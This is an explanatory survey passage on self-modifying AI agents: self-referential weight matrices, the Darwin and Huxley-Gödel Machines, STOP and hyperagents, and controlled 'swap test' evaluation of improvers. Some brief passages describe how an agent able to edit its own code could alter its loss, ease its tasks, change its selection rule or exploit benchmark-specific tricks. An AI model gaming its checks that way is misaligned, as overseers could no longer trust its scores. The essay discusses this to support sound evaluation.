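A learned optimizer and the model it trains are separate networks. A self-referential weight matrix combines them. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version of an idea Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s. At each step, the current matrix W turns an input into an output and three further quantities: a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. Leaving out some rescaling, the matrix then changes as follows:

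W′ = W + β (Wq − Wk) kᵀ

Before the update, the matrix W maps the key k to Wk. The update moves that output toward Wq, where q is the query, by an amount that depends on the learning rate β. W also produces the key, the query and the learning rate, so each update affects how W will change itself next, and there is no separate improver to edit.

Irie and colleagues tested the matrix on learning new categories from a few examples and on playing several computer-generated games, and found its performance competitive. These results show that such a network can learn useful self-modifications, but they don't show that it gets better at making them.

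Much stays fixed here too, since the form of the update never changes and ordinary training in an outer loop sets the initial matrix. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same kind of matrix, explains that the initial weights are the layer's only trainable parameters and encode the "seed self-modification algorithm". The matrix rewrites itself while running, but the outer loop has already selected a starting point from which the rewriting works well.

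### What carries over to agents that rewrite their code

Short-horizon bias probably carries over to self-modifying agents, and the noisy quadratic suggests that a short trial will undervalue edits that are slow to show benefits. A coding agent might raise its score at once by patching a prompt, or spend several rounds building a better debugging tool. If scores are noisy, the patch and any other edit that steadies the results will look better early on. This is only an analogy, since Wu and colleagues' equations describe gradient descent and do not predict how large the bias would be for an agent.

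An evaluator should test an agent's improver from different starting points, because the learned optimizer VeLO trained new models well but did poorly on partly trained ones. The improver always starts from the state left by previous edits, so tests from a clean installation may not predict how well it will do later.

The methods for training learned optimizers are much harder to transfer to agents that edit their own code. A small change to a learned optimizer's parameters θ usually changes its behavior only slightly, and an outer loop can average the results of many such changes to find a good direction. Code has no comparable notion of a small change, since deleting one word can disable the whole program. Learned optimizers also depend for their generality on a narrow interface, in which every network supplies gradients and accepts changes to its weights. An agent's tasks may not share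 such an interface, so a change that helps it repair software may have no counterpart in its other work.

A learned optimizer's narrow interface is also a safeguard, because the optimizer only outputs numbers that the training program adds to a model's weights. It cannot open the file that computes the loss, make the tasks easier, or change the rule that selects the next θ. An agent with access to its own code may be able to do all three, so a good score for its improver is harder to trust.

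Finally, training an improver this way is expensive. Each outer update for VeLO used 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. If a ten-round run of a coding agent cost $10 in model calls, one small adjustment to the improver based on 10,000 runs would cost $100,000. Agent developers usually have to judge a second-order change from far fewer runs.

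## Scoring a version by its descendants

An agent that keeps its old versions while it edits itself builds up a family tree. The search produces this tree anyway, so it takes little extra work to use it as evidence of which versions are good at improving themselves. If an ancestor's descendants keep getting better, that ancestor may have been good at improving itself, whatever its own score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses this idea to choose which version to edit next. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies mainly on each version's own score.

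### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The search in *Darwin Gödel Machine* starts from a single coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A language model reads the parent's log from a benchmark task, usually one it failed, and proposes a general improvement.
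3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which creates a child.
4. The search program tests the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

A parent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* gives the weight as

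σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of tasks solved, c is the number of children and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A childless version that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 30% has a weight of 0.12. Once the stronger version has three children, its weight falls to 0.125, and the two are about equally likely to come next.

The experimenters ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks require changes to real software repositories, while Polyglot tasks mostly require writing a new program in one of several languages. The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14% to 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The edits included finer control over which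 lines of a file the agent views, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and chooses the best. Many of the edits also helped with a different model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one point after the model was swapped.

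The paper also compares the full system with three reduced ones:

| Variant | Which version the search edits | Who writes the edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any in the archive | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best scorer so far | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Without self-improvement | Any in the archive | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Without an archive | The latest working version | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

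Removing the archive did the most damage. Without it, the agent has to build on every bad edit that doesn't stop it from working. The archive also keeps versions that look bad at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

### Are better coders better at editing themselves?

Choosing parents by their benchmark scores makes sense only if agents that are better at coding are also better at modifying themselves, which the paper names as a key assumption. The assumption is reasonable because editing one's own code is a coding task. But a benchmark task comes with a stated problem and tests for the solution, while an agent that edits itself also needs a good idea of what to change. Zhang and colleagues, comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine with their hyperagents, note that a fixed procedure designed by people supplies part of that idea in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

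Agents did better when improved versions wrote the edits than in the variant without self-improvement, which seems to support the assumption. However, Chen and colleagues point out that comparing a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run does not test whether a later improver is better than an earlier one when both start from the same state.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* found no sign in the public logs that better agents make better edits. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6. The average gain was 1.1 points, and it shrank slightly as the parent's score rose, though the confidence interval for this trend just includes zero.

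The same paper tests whether selection alone could explain the results. It simulates the search with edits whose true effects average zero, taking the spread of the effects, the noise and the share of working children from the real runs. The median best score in the simulated runs is 51%, close to the real run's 50%, and nine in ten simulated runs end between 37% and 65%. For the variant in which the starting agent writes every edit, that range is 31% to 59%. The real results, 50% for the full system and 39% for the variant, each fall inside both ranges, so a single run of each on SWE-bench cannot establish that self-improvement made the difference, though the simulation doesn't rule it out. The evidence on Polyglot is somewhat better, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the variant's 28%.

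The improvers do differ in one logged measure, the share of children that could still edit code. On SWE-bench, this share was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the starting agent wrote the edits. But it was also 32.5% in the variant without an archive, where agents did edit themselves, so self-editing alone does not explain the difference.

### Metaproductivity

Wang and colleagues call the gap between an agent's task score and its capacity for later improvement the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. They treat the search as a growing tree. At each step, the search can expand the tree, by having some version create a child, or test an existing version on one more task. When the budget runs out, it returns one agent. With J again standing for the task score, their two measures of an agent a are:

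GMP(a) = the expected J of the agent chosen from the whole finished tree, if the search expands a next

CMP(a) = the expected J of the agent chosen from a's clade in the finished tree, if the search expands a next

GMP stands for global metaproductivity and CMP for clade metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, a term Wang and colleagues take from the biologist Julian Huxley. A search should maximize GMP, but GMP describes any one agent poorly. Expanding a hopeless agent once barely lowers GMP, because the final agent can come from elsewhere in the tree. The hopeless agent's CMP, however, would be low.

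CMP resembles the improver value V but differs in two ways. V compares improvers that start from the same task part, while CMP scores a whole version, so an agent can have a high CMP just because it is already good at the tasks. CMP also depends on the search policy and the remaining budget. In the earlier example of an edit that lowers the score now but speeds up later gains, the edited version has the higher CMP with ten rounds left but the lower CMP with two.

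Nobody can observe CMP during the search, since it is about the finished tree. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in a's clade / tests taken in a's clade

CMP measures the best agent in the clade, while this formula takes an average. The search narrows the gap by giving more tests to agents that have done well, so they count for more in the average.

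### A small tree

Suppose agent A has children B and C, each of which has two children, and every agent has taken 10 tests.

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Passed in clade | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 of 10 | 36 of 70 | 0.51 |
| B | A | 6 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 0.50 |
| C | A | 4 of 10 | 17 of 30 | 0.57 |
| D | B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |
| E | B | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
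| F | C | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
| G | C | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |

B has a higher score than C, but C has the higher pooled estimate because both of its children improved on it, while both of B's children did worse than B. If the search tests F on 40 more tasks and F passes 28, C's estimate rises to 45/70 = 0.64, closer to the 0.7 of its best descendant.

The search does not simply expand the agent with the highest estimate, because an estimate based on few tests may be wrong. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent from a distribution reflecting the evidence and picks the agent with the largest draw. For a clade with s passes and f failures, the distribution is

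Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f))

The distribution has a mean of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f) and gets narrower as tests accumulate. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and grows. The distributions for B and C start as Beta(16, 16) and Beta(18, 14), and C gets the larger draw about 70% of the time. With a tenth of the budget left, τ is 10 and C gets the larger draw about 94% of the time. All seven agents are included in the draw, and F is the most likely to get the largest value.

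The search chooses which agent to test next by a similar draw that uses only each agent's own results. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the current number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

At the end, the search returns the agent with the strongest evidence of a high pass rate. It uses each agent's own tests to estimate a distribution for that agent's true pass rate, takes a low percentile of each distribution, and picks the agent with the highest value. For example, the 1st percentile is 0.32 for an agent that passed 3 out of 3 tests and about 0.52 for one that passed 40 out of 60, so the search would pick the second agent.

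### What Theorem 1 establishes

The link to the Gödel machine is a theorem: under Assumption 1, access to the true CMP is sufficient to implement a Gödel machine. Wang and colleagues list four conditions in the main text and add two in the appendix. Together they are:

- Only the final agent's utility counts, and there are no rewards along the way.
- Utility is performance on the evaluation tasks, and trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
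- The machine has a complete set of axioms and full knowledge of the utility function.
- The budget is finite and known.
- Finding proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

The machine in the theorem is also simpler than Schmidhuber's. At each step it is given one parent, one child and the remaining budget, and it keeps one of the two agents. It can't go back to an agent it has rejected, and at the end it must output the last parent or the last child. The final agent therefore comes from the clade of whichever agent the machine keeps now. Each agent's CMP equals the expected final score if the machine keeps that agent, so the best choice is the agent with the higher CMP. In a tie the machine keeps the parent.

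This is correct, but it is close to saying that a machine given the value of each choice can make the best one. The hard part of a Gödel machine is establishing that value, and here the oracle supplies it. The assumptions also remove most of what made Schmidhuber's original problem difficult: the single life, the rewards along the way and the computation needed to search for proofs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also differs from the machine in the theorem. It can go back to any agent in the tree, its experiments limit the number of tests rather than the number of self-modifications, and it uses a pooled average of past results instead of the true CMP. No theorem establishes how good its decisions are with that substitute.

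### How well the scores predict the best descendant

The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Wang and colleagues compared their own method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always edits the best scorer so far. They allowed each method up to 800 tests and measured how well different scores predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. They used Polyglot and a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks called SWE-Verified-60, on which SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. The weighted correlations give an agent more weight when its prediction is based on more tests.

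| Score used as the predictor | SWE-Verified-60, weighted | SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Pooled estimate, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A naive version of this comparison would unfairly favor the pooled estimate, because the pool includes the best descendant's results. Wang and colleagues removed this leakage by leaving the ancestor itself out of both the prediction and the target. They also left the entire branch containing the best descendant, starting from the ancestor's child, out of the prediction. In the small tree, C's best descendant is F, with 0.7, so the prediction for C uses only G's results and is 0.6. For B, the target is D's 0.5 and the prediction is E's 0.4. For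 A, the best descendant is again F, so removing C's branch leaves only B's branch, with 15 out of 30.

The low correlations in the first two rows are good evidence that task score is a poor guide to later improvement. The pooled estimate's advantage is harder to interpret because it comes from a third tree. The first two rows both use the agent's own score as the predictor and still differ by 0.16 on SWE-Verified-60, apparently because the two searches grew different trees. Computing both predictors on the same tree would be a cleaner test. On SWE-Verified-60, the advantage also nearly disappears without the weighting (0.512 to 0.444). The correction works only for ancestors with tested descendants through at least two children, since otherwise it leaves no data to predict from.

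The search's predictions can also be self-fulfilling, because it gives promising clades more children, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. If every descendant were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the best of 2 scores would exceed the true score by 2.8 points on average, and the best of 20 by 9.3. Removing the best branch from the prediction doesn't remove this effect from the target.

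The method found good coding agents. On SWE-Verified-60, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and SICA reached 50%. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60. On Polyglot, the three systems reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-Verified-60 and about a seventh on Polyglot, partly because it tests and edits agents in parallel.

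A larger search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent also solved 40.1% of SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, compared with 34.8% for its starting version and 39.6% for the human-designed SWE-agent. The gain in coding ability therefore seems to be real, but it is a gain in the task part and does not show whether the ancestors with high estimates were better improvers.

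### Where the estimate goes wrong

A clade's estimate uses only scores on the benchmark that guides the search. If an ancestor introduces a trick that works only on that benchmark, every descendant that inherits the trick adds to the ancestor's credit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports a possible case of this in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which it compares with its own system. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved an agent on Polyglot, raising the score there from 50.8% to 77.9%. On part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the evolved agent scored 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the original agent.

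Descendants also inherit most of their ancestor's task score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, a 10-point difference between two parents corresponded to a difference of about 6.5 points between their children. A strong agent with a mediocre improver can therefore have a higher-scoring clade than a weak agent with an excellent one. The language model also has a large effect on the result. Every version in Wang and colleagues' SWE-bench experiment used GPT-5 to write its edits, and a good edit may reflect what GPT-5 knows about coding agents more than anything the ancestor passed on. Separating the improver's contribution from the model's would require giving two different improvers the same model and the same code to edit.

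The Mendel Gödel Machine shows how much can depend on the rest of the search. It keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents but changes the evidence the editor sees. That evidence had room for improvement, since in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs only 12 of 145 edits repaired the failure the editor had been working from, when about 16 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The new system adds two kinds of edit, one in which the editor compares the agent's attempts at several tasks and one in which it compares the agent's attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch.

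With 200 tests each, the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 93.2% on the Polyglot subset and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 77.9%. On SWE-Verified-60, they scored 78.3% and 73.3%. Removing either new kind of edit lowered the Polyglot score to between 74% and 80%. Budget limits kept Liu, Liu and colleagues to only a few independent runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But if the same ancestor can have much better descendants under a different editing procedure, its metaproductivity depends partly on that procedure. Liu, Feng and colleagues make the same point about lineage estimates in general.

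Credit can also go to the wrong branch when an edit borrows from another one. The child joins the branch of the agent being edited, even when the useful idea came from elsewhere, so its success raises the pooled estimate for that agent's ancestors and not for those of the agent that supplied the idea. Biologists face the same problem when they score lineages. In *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, Palmer and Feldman (2012) do not allow two lineages to fuse, because one that contributed almost nothing could then "hitchhike" on the success of the other.

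Another weakness is that the evidence arrives late. An agent without children has no descendants to pool, so its estimate is just its own score, the measure the method was supposed to improve on. Before its first test, the agent doesn't have even that score. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, note that the distribution for an untested agent is Beta(τ, τ), with a mean of one half, regardless of which edit created it. They fit a simple formula that scores an edit from its text and the parent agent's score, before anyone runs the new agent.

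Over twelve runs in each of four settings, their formula led to agents with higher average held-out scores than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule did, by 0.1 to 2.7 points. The only confidence interval they give for this comparison, in one setting, includes zero. Selection by clade in turn beat a rule based on the parent's score in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. This is useful support for pooling because the scores come from tasks outside the search, but the comparison isn't clean. The rule based on the parent's score used most of its tests for calibration and created only 24 children during the search, compared with 144 or 176 for selection by clade.

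Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, object that the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents on randomly chosen tasks, so an agent that happens to get easy ones looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests and then do much worse, because easy tasks finish sooner when tests run in parallel. Fu and colleagues give every agent the same tasks, and meanwhile have a language model compare new agents with earlier ones by reading their code. Ten such comparisons cost about $0.44, while a test on 50 tasks costs about $6. With the coding model Wang and colleagues had used, Fu and colleagues' best agent scored 31.1% on Polyglot, about the same as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 30.5%, and the search took less processor time. With o3-mini, their method reached 35.1%. The language model's comparisons are available early, but they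 are predictions based on code and don't measure what an agent's descendants can do.

Bad luck has the opposite effect and is harder to detect. An agent that truly solves 40% of tasks has an 8% chance of failing its first five tests. At the start of the search, its distribution would then be Beta(1, 6), and a draw would exceed 0.5 only 1.6% of the time. When half the budget has been used, that falls to 0.2%. The search will hardly ever expand such an agent, so the descendants it would have had can't be evaluated or included in the correlations in the table above.

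### Second-order selection in bacteria

Evolutionary biologists have a similar problem when they ask whether one lineage beat another because it was better at adapting or because it was lucky. They call a lineage's capacity for further adaptation its evolvability, and they call selection for this capacity, rather than for present fitness, second-order selection. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) found a clear case in a long-running *E. coli* experiment.

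The researchers revived four strains from frozen samples of one population at generation 500. Two had mutations that later took over the population (the eventual winners), and two came from lineages that later died out (the eventual losers). The winners were 6.3% less fit than the losers. Had that gap stayed the same, the winners would have disappeared in about 350 more generations.

Woods and colleagues could not tell from the original history whether the winners had been lucky, so they reran it, starting ten new populations from each of the four strains and letting all forty evolve separately for 883 generations under the original conditions. They then took one descendant from each population and compared the winners' descendants with the losers'. The winners' descendants were now 2.1% fitter on average, though not every one was fitter than every loser's descendant. They would expect that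 average difference by chance only about 2.4% of the time.

A shorter trial would have picked the wrong strains. The researchers calculated that the eventual winners were still about 4.5% behind after the first beneficial mutation had spread in each population. Palmer and Feldman found the same pattern over longer periods in simulations. In a constant environment, a lineage with a mutation rate of 1 in 100 was ahead after 100 generations, one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 was ahead after 1,000, and lineages with even lower rates kept taking the lead after that.

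The losers carried an early mutation in a gene called *topA* that helped them at once but cancelled most or all of the benefit of later mutations in another gene, *spoT*. Mutations in *spoT* turned up in 6 of the 20 winner populations and none of the 20 loser populations. The winners did not owe their success to a better way of producing mutations, since the researchers found almost the same number in the strains they sequenced, 16 in four descended from winners and 15 in four descended from losers.

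A coding agent's descendants could do well for the same reason. Its code might be easy to extend, or might lack a shortcut that blocks later edits, while its improver is no better than any other. A high CMP does not distinguish these cases from a better improver. Bacteria can also change how they produce variation, which is closer to a second-order change. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a switch between the two.

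Present fitness is still informative in many cases. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* reports that initial fitness was the best predictor of long-term success in all six environments tested, although results varied among the fittest strains. Fitter microbial strains also tend to have less capacity for further adaptation. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern the rule of declining adaptability. If agents follow the same pattern, an early version may have impressive descendants mainly because it had the most left to improve.

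A family tree like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's corresponds to the original history of the bacteria. Each ancestor in the tree had only one chance and competed with the others for budget. Rerunning the search ten times for each of four versions of a coding agent would take forty searches. That would cost about $1,400 at the $34 Fu and colleagues paid for their cheapest reported search, or $880,000 at the $22,000 they cite for earlier methods on SWE-bench.

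## Running the edited improver in a controlled trial

To find out which strains of bacteria were better at adapting, Woods and colleagues restarted them all under the same conditions. An evaluator can test a second-order change in the same way. The old improver, I, and the edited one, I′, each get a copy of the same starting task part, T₀, with the same tasks and the same budget. Each works for n rounds without changing, and an outside test then scores the task part it has produced. The difference between the scores estimates

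V(I′; T₀, n) − V(I; T₀, n)

Chen and colleagues call this comparison a swap test. Each run in it is a nested trial, like an inner run of a learned optimizer.

### What each control rules out

If the two improvers started from different task parts, the one with more room for improvement could look better for that reason alone. A shared start also separates the improver from any first-order change that came with the edit. In the earlier example, the edited version began at 57 instead of 60 but gained 2 points a round instead of 1. Pairing each improver with each task part gives these scores after ten rounds:

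| | Old improver | Edited improver |
|---|---|---|
| Old task part (60) | 70 | 80 |
| Edited task part (57) | 67 | 77 |

The edited improver adds 10 points with either task part, and the edited task part subtracts 3 points with either improver. Real results may be less consistent, because an improver can depend on the task part that developed alongside it. If I′ reads a log file that only the edited task part writes, it will do well in the bottom right cell and badly in the top right one. Han and colleagues recommend a shared start partly to control for this co-adaptation.

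Giving the original and edited improvers equal budgets rules out more searching as the reason the edited one did better, but whether the budgets are equal depends on the unit. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting the gain against evaluation calls, tokens and computing time. An improver can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on another.

Han and colleagues also describe a stricter trial in which both improvers receive the same recorded experience. This trial measures how well each improver uses experience, but not how well it chooses what to try.

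Freezing matters because the old improver might otherwise edit itself into something like the new one by the third round.

The outside test matters most when the edit changes the checker. Each improver uses its own checker during its run, so one with a loose checker will accept more edits, but the outside test scores only what those edits produced. Chen and colleagues add that the outside grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided development. If the same language model does both jobs, an agent that has learned to write what that model rates highly will also do well on the outside test.

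Finally, Han and colleagues ask for each improver's absolute gain as well as the difference between the two. If the old improver loses 3 points over a run and the edited one loses 1, the edited one wins the comparison but still isn't worth running, because it lowers the score.

### STOP: an improver that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, carried out an early version of this test with language models. They started from a short program, the seed improver, which asks a language model for several better versions of a solution, scores them and returns the best. They then gave the seed improver its own code to improve. To score a candidate improver, they defined its meta-utility:

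û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u( I(u, s, L) )

D is a set of tasks, each with a scoring function u and a starting solution s, and L is the language model, which never changes. Every candidate improver therefore starts from the same solutions and uses the same model. Its meta-utility û is the average score of the solutions it returns, which is the improver value V for a single round, averaged over tasks. In each round of self-improvement, the current improver rewrites its own code with û as the scoring function, and the result becomes the next improver.

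Meta-utility is higher for improvers that are better at improving ordinary programs. Zelikman and colleagues expected such improvers to often be good at improving improvers too, but note that this may not hold in every run.

The main task was learning parity with noise. Each example is a ten-bit string labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and a few labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average meta-utility over five runs, measured on new instances of the task, rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%.

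The seed improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. Anyone who chose the model by that score would have picked GPT-3.5, which later made its improver worse. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies, such as replacing random strings in the code, that did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's longer code. STOP also replaces the improver after every round without checking that the new one beats the old one, so it uses even a bad rewrite to produce the next improver.

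Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds and compared it with the seed improver on five new tasks, with the same starting solutions. The selected improver did better on all five. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, it scored 75.1% and the seed 21.2%, while on a version of the quadratic assignment problem the two were close, at 22.1% and 20.6%. This is close to the controlled trial described above. But the researchers chose a good improver for the comparison, so it shows that STOP can produce a better improver, not how often it does.

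### Hyperagents

Zhang and colleagues have run the most thorough trials of this kind on agents that edit their own code. Their agents, called hyperagents, are single programs that each contain a task agent and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. The search method comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed procedure decides what each edit should try to improve. In a hyperagent, the meta agent makes that decision and can rewrite how it decides.

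The first hyperagent is minimal. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. Its meta agent has tools for running commands and editing files, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations remaining.

Later versions can change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow of both agents, and the number of model calls they make. They cannot change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, they also cannot change the rule that picks which version to edit next. These limits protect almost all of the checker from editing, but not the proposer.

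The main experiment had two kinds of task. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which a training program uses to teach a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its torso as high as possible, and jumping is the best way to do that. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations each.

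| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hyperagent, before any edits | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Initial meta agent writes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagents beat the runs with a frozen meta agent by a statistically significant margin, so letting the improver change helped over a whole run. They also outperformed the customized Darwin Gödel Machine, but that difference was not statistically significant. On coding tasks, where the Darwin Gödel Machine needs no customizing, the two systems made similar gains.

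### Measuring what a frozen improver can produce

To test the meta agents themselves, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k:

imp@k = J(best new task agent) − J(A)

A frozen meta agent produces up to k new task agents from the starting task agent, A, and its descendants. The best one is chosen by validation score, and J is the score on test tasks not used in the search. (The formula in the paper's appendix takes the highest score on the evaluation tasks, which would favor agents that scored well by luck, but the experiments used validation scores to choose.) The measure is close to V minus the starting score. The main difference is that it counts the best agent instead of the last, so if an improver produces one good agent and 49 useless ones, the useless ones don't lower its score.

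The trial used a kind of task that none of the meta agents had worked on. The agent had to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and its score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs. They chose it by a growth score:

G(a) = the average, over all descendants d of a, of (score of d − score of a) × 0.6^(number of edits from a to d)

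The growth score, like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure, rates a version by how its descendants perform, but it subtracts the version's own score and gives less weight to distant descendants. For example, a descendant that scores 0.10 higher after two edits contributes 0.036 to the average. The transfer trial also tests the growth score, but only on hyperagents that it rated highly. Including a few with low growth scores would have shown whether the score predicts performance in the trial.

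With k = 50, the transferred hyperagents had a median improvement of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the initial hyperagent. Agents transferred from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine also had a median of 0.0, which suggests that their earlier gains depended on the customization.

This comparison moved whole hyperagents, so both the task agents and the meta agents differed. In a November 2026 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues separated the two with a swap test. They sorted each hyperagent's accumulated code changes by file, then kept only the changes to the task agent in one condition and only the changes to the meta agent in another. They also reset the meta agent before every edit to keep it the same throughout.

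| Part moved to math grading | Median improvement@50 | The five runs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

All ten runs with a transferred meta agent improved by at least 0.54, while only one of the ten runs without a transferred meta agent improved by more than 0.19. The five meta agents came from separate runs, so the result does not depend on a single meta agent that happened to be good. These results are strong evidence that edits made while working on paper review and robot rewards produced meta agents that were better at improving a math grader.

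The evolved meta agents had acquired several tools that could explain the transfer. Some recorded scores across versions or kept notes on which changes had worked. Another checked whether predictions had collapsed into a single answer. It flagged a paper reviewer that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After a correction, the reviewer was right 63% of the time. None of these tools is specific to reviewing papers or training robots. Zhang and colleagues read the code and credit the tools with the transfer, but confirming this would require removing them one at a time.

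### What the zero baseline hides

The initial task agent scored 0.0 at math grading because it did not return its grades in the required format. It also scored 0.0 at paper review for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues attribute the paper review score to a failure of the interface and state that the underlying model could do better. Part of the early improvement in paper review therefore came from the agent learning how to return an answer.

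A format failure also makes the search unusually hard for a poor improver. If a new grader gets none of its first ten problems right, it receives a zero without further testing. Until an edit fixes the format, every version has the same score, so the scores do not show which ones are worth building on. Once an edit fixes it, the score can jump. ProofAutoGrader, a human-written grader consisting of one long prompt, scores 0.670 on the same test, so much of the 0.63 may come from asking the language model a clear question and reading its answer correctly.

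In the swap test, the transferred improvers were much better at getting a broken agent to work. This ability is useful and general, but the result is weaker evidence that they would be better at improving an agent that already works.

In the first of two longer experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 iterations and allowed the meta agents to change. The best graders had a median score of 0.640 when runs started from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when they started from the initial one, a difference that was not significant. With more time and permission to edit itself, the initial hyperagent had nearly caught up, so transfer mostly provided a faster start.

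Zhang and colleagues see this result as a sign that self-improvements can compound. They argue that gains are harder at high scores, so even a small one is meaningful. That may be true, but it does not make a difference of 0.03 less likely to be chance. Chen and colleagues require stronger evidence of compounding, from repeated swap tests in which the advantage grows with each new improver.

The second experiment avoided the format problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader and a transferred meta agent. After 200 iterations, the score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700. On the whole benchmark, which includes the problems used in the search, it rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The experiment would have been a controlled trial of the improvers on a task agent that already worked if it had included a run of the initial meta agent from the same start.

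Every improver got 50 iterations, but the budgets were not strictly equal because an evolved meta agent could make more model calls in each iteration, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest matching token use or spending in future comparisons.

### Letting the agent choose which version to edit

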